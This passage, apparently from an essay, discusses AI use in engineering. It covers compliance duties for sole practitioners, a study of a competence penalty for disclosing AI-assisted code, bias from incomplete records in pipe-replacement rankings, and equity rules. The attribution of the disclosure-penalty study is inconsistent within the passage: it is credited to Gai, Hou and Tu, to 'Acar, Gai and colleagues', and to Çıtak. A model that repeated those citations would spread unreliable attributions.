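| Duty | Hours a year |
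|---|---|
| Four quarterly risk reviews, two hours each | 8 |
| Keeping the register up to date | 4 |
| Questions to three suppliers, two hours each | 6 |
| Two written reliability decisions a week for 46 weeks, 15 minutes each | 23 |

The reviews, register and supplier questions take 18 hours, or 1.1% of a 1,600-hour working year. If the same duties took a firm of 100 people five times as long, they would use 90 of its 160,000 hours, or less than 0.06%. The burden per person is 20 times heavier for the sole practitioner. But the time spent on written decisions grows with the amount of AI-assisted work, so it is the same share of everyone's time if everyone uses AI equally.

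This suggests reducing the fixed duties but keeping the written decisions, which also do more to make the surveyor think. A professional body could put the standard questions to each supplier once, publish the answers, and maintain a risk register for common tools that small firms could adapt. That would serve clients better than an exemption. Suppliers who ignore a letter from a single surveyor would also probably answer one from a body with thousands of members.

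Independent checking costs a sole practitioner more than paperwork does, because there is no colleague to check a design and even an ordinary second look means paying an outsider. If the practitioner writes the reliability decision and nobody else reads it, the check may be weak even if the record is perfect.

### What it costs to admit using AI

Surveyors and Newfoundland's engineers must tell clients about significant AI use, and software teams increasingly label changes that AI helped write. These labels help reviewers but may also lower people's opinion of the engineer.

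Phyliss Jia Gai, Jiayi Hou and Yanping Tu tested this at a large technology company. As Acar, Gai and colleagues (2025), in *Research: The Hidden Penalty of Using AI at Work*, explain, 1,026 engineers assessed a piece of Python code that another engineer had supposedly written with or without AI. Everyone saw the same code. Çıtak (2025), in *Fear of judgment deters women from AI tools*, gives the fullest figures. Half of the raters were women, and the supposed author was either a man or a woman. Raters scored the author's competence on an 11-point scale, and the average fell from 6.80 without AI to 6.18 with it, or by 9%:

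| Supposed author | Raters | Drop in competence score when the author used AI |
|---|---|---|
| Men and women | All | 0.62 |
| Men | All | 0.41 |
| Women | All | 0.83 |
| Men and women | Engineers who hadn't adopted AI | 0.90 |
| Men and women | Engineers who had adopted AI | No significant change |
| Women | Men who hadn't adopted AI | 1.79 |

The raters marked down the person, even though they didn't think the code itself was significantly worse. The trade site LeadDev puts the drop at 26% for women rated by men who hadn't adopted AI.

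The extra penalty for women as a whole is less certain than the press coverage suggests. A rough calculation from the published figures puts women's drop at 0.42 points more than men's, with a 95% confidence interval from just below zero to about 0.9. Gai said in HR Reporter's *‘Competence penalty’* that men suffer no penalty, which doesn't fit their drop of 0.41. It is clearer that the penalty came from engineers who didn't use AI themselves.

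Fear of the penalty may keep people from using AI. A year after the company installed an AI assistant on every engineer's computer, only 43% of the men and 31% of the women had tried it. In a separate survey of 919 engineers, 61% of those who expected almost no penalty had adopted the assistant, compared with 33% of those who expected a large one. Women expected only slightly more of a penalty than men (1.96 compared with 1.75 on a seven-point scale), so this fear can explain only part of the difference in use.

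A later study, *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases* (Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues, 2026), found no detectable penalty for disclosed AI use among 447 Microsoft engineers, almost 98% of whom used AI to write code themselves. Each engineer rated four pieces of code. A sentence in the description said whether the author had used AI, and a label gave the author's job level. The confidence interval rules out a penalty as large as the one Gai's team found. However, some reviewers may have missed the sentence about AI use, since the researchers didn't check whether everyone had noticed it.

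The same reviewers rated identical code as worse in quality, less readable and less secure when its author was described as junior. Butler and colleagues gave the authors gender-neutral names, so they can't say whether disclosing AI use lowers women's ratings more than men's. Bias against women also exists without any AI label. *Decoding Gender Bias* (Amer, Craig and Van Effenterre, 2024) examined 60,000 mock interviews for software jobs, in which women got lower ratings for their code than men. Automated measures of how well the code performed explained only half of the gap.

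Gai concludes that employers probably shouldn't force people to disclose AI use, because those who fear the penalty will avoid the tools or lie. In safety-critical engineering, dropping mandatory disclosure would go too far. The person checking the clinic's beams needs to know that an agent sized them, because agents make different mistakes from junior engineers. But the checker doesn't need to know the designer's sex or job level. A firm could record AI use in the audit trail, show it to the checker without the designer's name, and leave it out of performance reviews. Withholding the name works less well in small firms, where everyone knows who designed what.

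### A repair list that follows the complaints

Biased records can make a tool unfair even if nobody who built or used it was prejudiced. Suppose a water company uses AI to rank districts for pipe replacement by the number of recorded bursts. Two districts have the same length of pipe:

| | Richer district | Poorer district |
|---|---|---|
| Actual bursts last year | 30 | 40 |
| Share that reached the records | 90% | 45% |
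| Recorded bursts | 27 | 18 |

The tool puts the richer district first, although pipes in the poorer one burst a third more often. Testing the tool on last year's records wouldn't reveal the problem, because those records have the same gap. The bias can also grow, because crews who replace pipes in the richer district note the condition of the neighbouring ones, which improves that district's records further.

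If the company knew what share of each district's bursts reached the records, it could correct the ranking by dividing 27 by 0.90 and 18 by 0.45, which gives the actual totals of 30 and 40. It could estimate those shares by inspecting a random sample of pipes in each district. Zhi Liu, Uma Bhandaram and Nikhil Garg published a cheaper method in 2024 that uses duplicate reports. A city doesn't know how long a fallen tree or a leak went unreported, but more people report it until a crew deals with it, and the pace of those later reports shows how quickly residents there tend to report problems. Using data from New York and Chicago, the researchers found that reporting speed differed widely between neighbourhoods, even for similar incidents.

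Complete records wouldn't remove every unfairness. If the company set the tool to minimize the dollar value of property damage, a burst beside expensive houses would rank above an identical one beside cheap houses. This unfairness would come from the company's choice of what to value, so an engineer could find it only by reading the tool's objective, not by checking its data.

Plevris and Hosamo (2025), in *Responsible AI in structural engineering*, describe an invented case with higher stakes. A city trains a tool on records of its downtown high-rises and uses it to decide which structures to strengthen against earthquakes. The tool favours the high-rises, and a moderate earthquake badly damages a rural bridge and a small hospital that the data barely covered. As a starting point for discussion, they propose a framework with three parts. The technical part covers bias, validation and explanations,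 the governance part covers industry standards and human oversight, and the professional part covers equity, accessibility and engineers' awareness of ethics. Because the paper's cases are fictional, they illustrate how bias could cause harm but are not evidence of how often it does.

### What the rules ask for and what people do

Most professional guidance on equity asks people to consider it. The Engineering Council's working group recommended considering AI guidance that would cover equality and inclusion, and said that poor digital access should not disadvantage students or people applying for registration. It also advised against naming AI in the profession's competence standards, because the text would soon be out of date. Engineering X calls for representative data and suggests assessing algorithms or using artificial data to fill gaps. Artificial data needs care, though, because generating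 it requires assumptions, such as how often pipes burst in a poorer district.

The EU AI Act is firmer. It requires high-risk systems to comply with EU accessibility law and to use training data that suits the place where they will be used. It leaves diverse design teams and stakeholder involvement to voluntary codes. But the requirements for high-risk systems haven't taken effect yet, and they may not cover a tool that ranks pipes for maintenance.

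There is little evidence that engineering firms carry out bias checks. In its surveys, RICS asked firms how well they followed the standard as a whole, so the answers don't show whether any of them had tested a tool for bias. Experience with hiring software isn't encouraging. New York City has required employers to publish bias audits of certain automated hiring tools since 2023. Lucas Wright and colleagues looked at 391 employers and found audits from only 18. Employers decide for themselves whether the law covers their tools, so some of the others may have had nothing to publish.

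Boston provides a better example, from before the current AI tools. The city developed a phone app that detected potholes as people drove over them. Officials asked where the data would come from, and needed no ethics framework to see that districts with fewer smartphones would send fewer reports. They therefore gave the app first to road inspectors, who covered the whole city.

### Whether safety and competence should come first

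Some engineers would object that equity duties distract from the job. The first duty in NSPE's code is to the safety, health and welfare of the public, and a reviewer with one day for a calculation package has no time for stakeholder consultation. Engineers can check whether a beam sags more than the limit, but people can argue indefinitely about what is fair. On this view, engineers should make things safe, and elected officials should decide who gets what. Lowering the standard of competence to help small firms or newcomers would also put the public at risk.

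The replacement of lead pipes in Flint, Michigan, supports this view. In 2017 the city used a statistical model to choose where to dig, and about 70% of the homes that crews checked needed new pipes. Many residents worried that the crews had passed them over. In 2018 the city largely abandoned the model and had crews dig house by house across all its districts. Alexis Madrigal reported in The Atlantic that crews then found pipes to replace at only 1,567 (15%) of the 10,531 homes they checked. The rate would have fallen somewhat anyway, because crews had already visited many of the homes most likely to need new pipes. Still, treating every district alike left some families drinking water from lead pipes for longer.

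But the objection doesn't apply to biased data. If a tool ranks the wrong district first, its estimate of the danger is wrong, and an engineer who relies on it without asking how complete the records are has made a technical mistake. Checking for this bias is part of competence, and firms should do it for the same reason that they check support conditions. Fair access to tools and a fair share of the paperwork are separate matters, and firms, professional bodies and governments can improve both without asking reviewers to accept weaker designs.

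Even with accurate data, safety alone can't settle which bridges to repair first. Ranking them by the number of people at risk will put a village bridge below a busy city bridge every year, so the village bridge may never be repaired. A council could decide that no bridge should fall below a minimum condition, even if the same money would protect more people elsewhere. Engineers can tell the council how much extra risk that decision creates and for whom, but only if they understand the ranking well enough to explain it.
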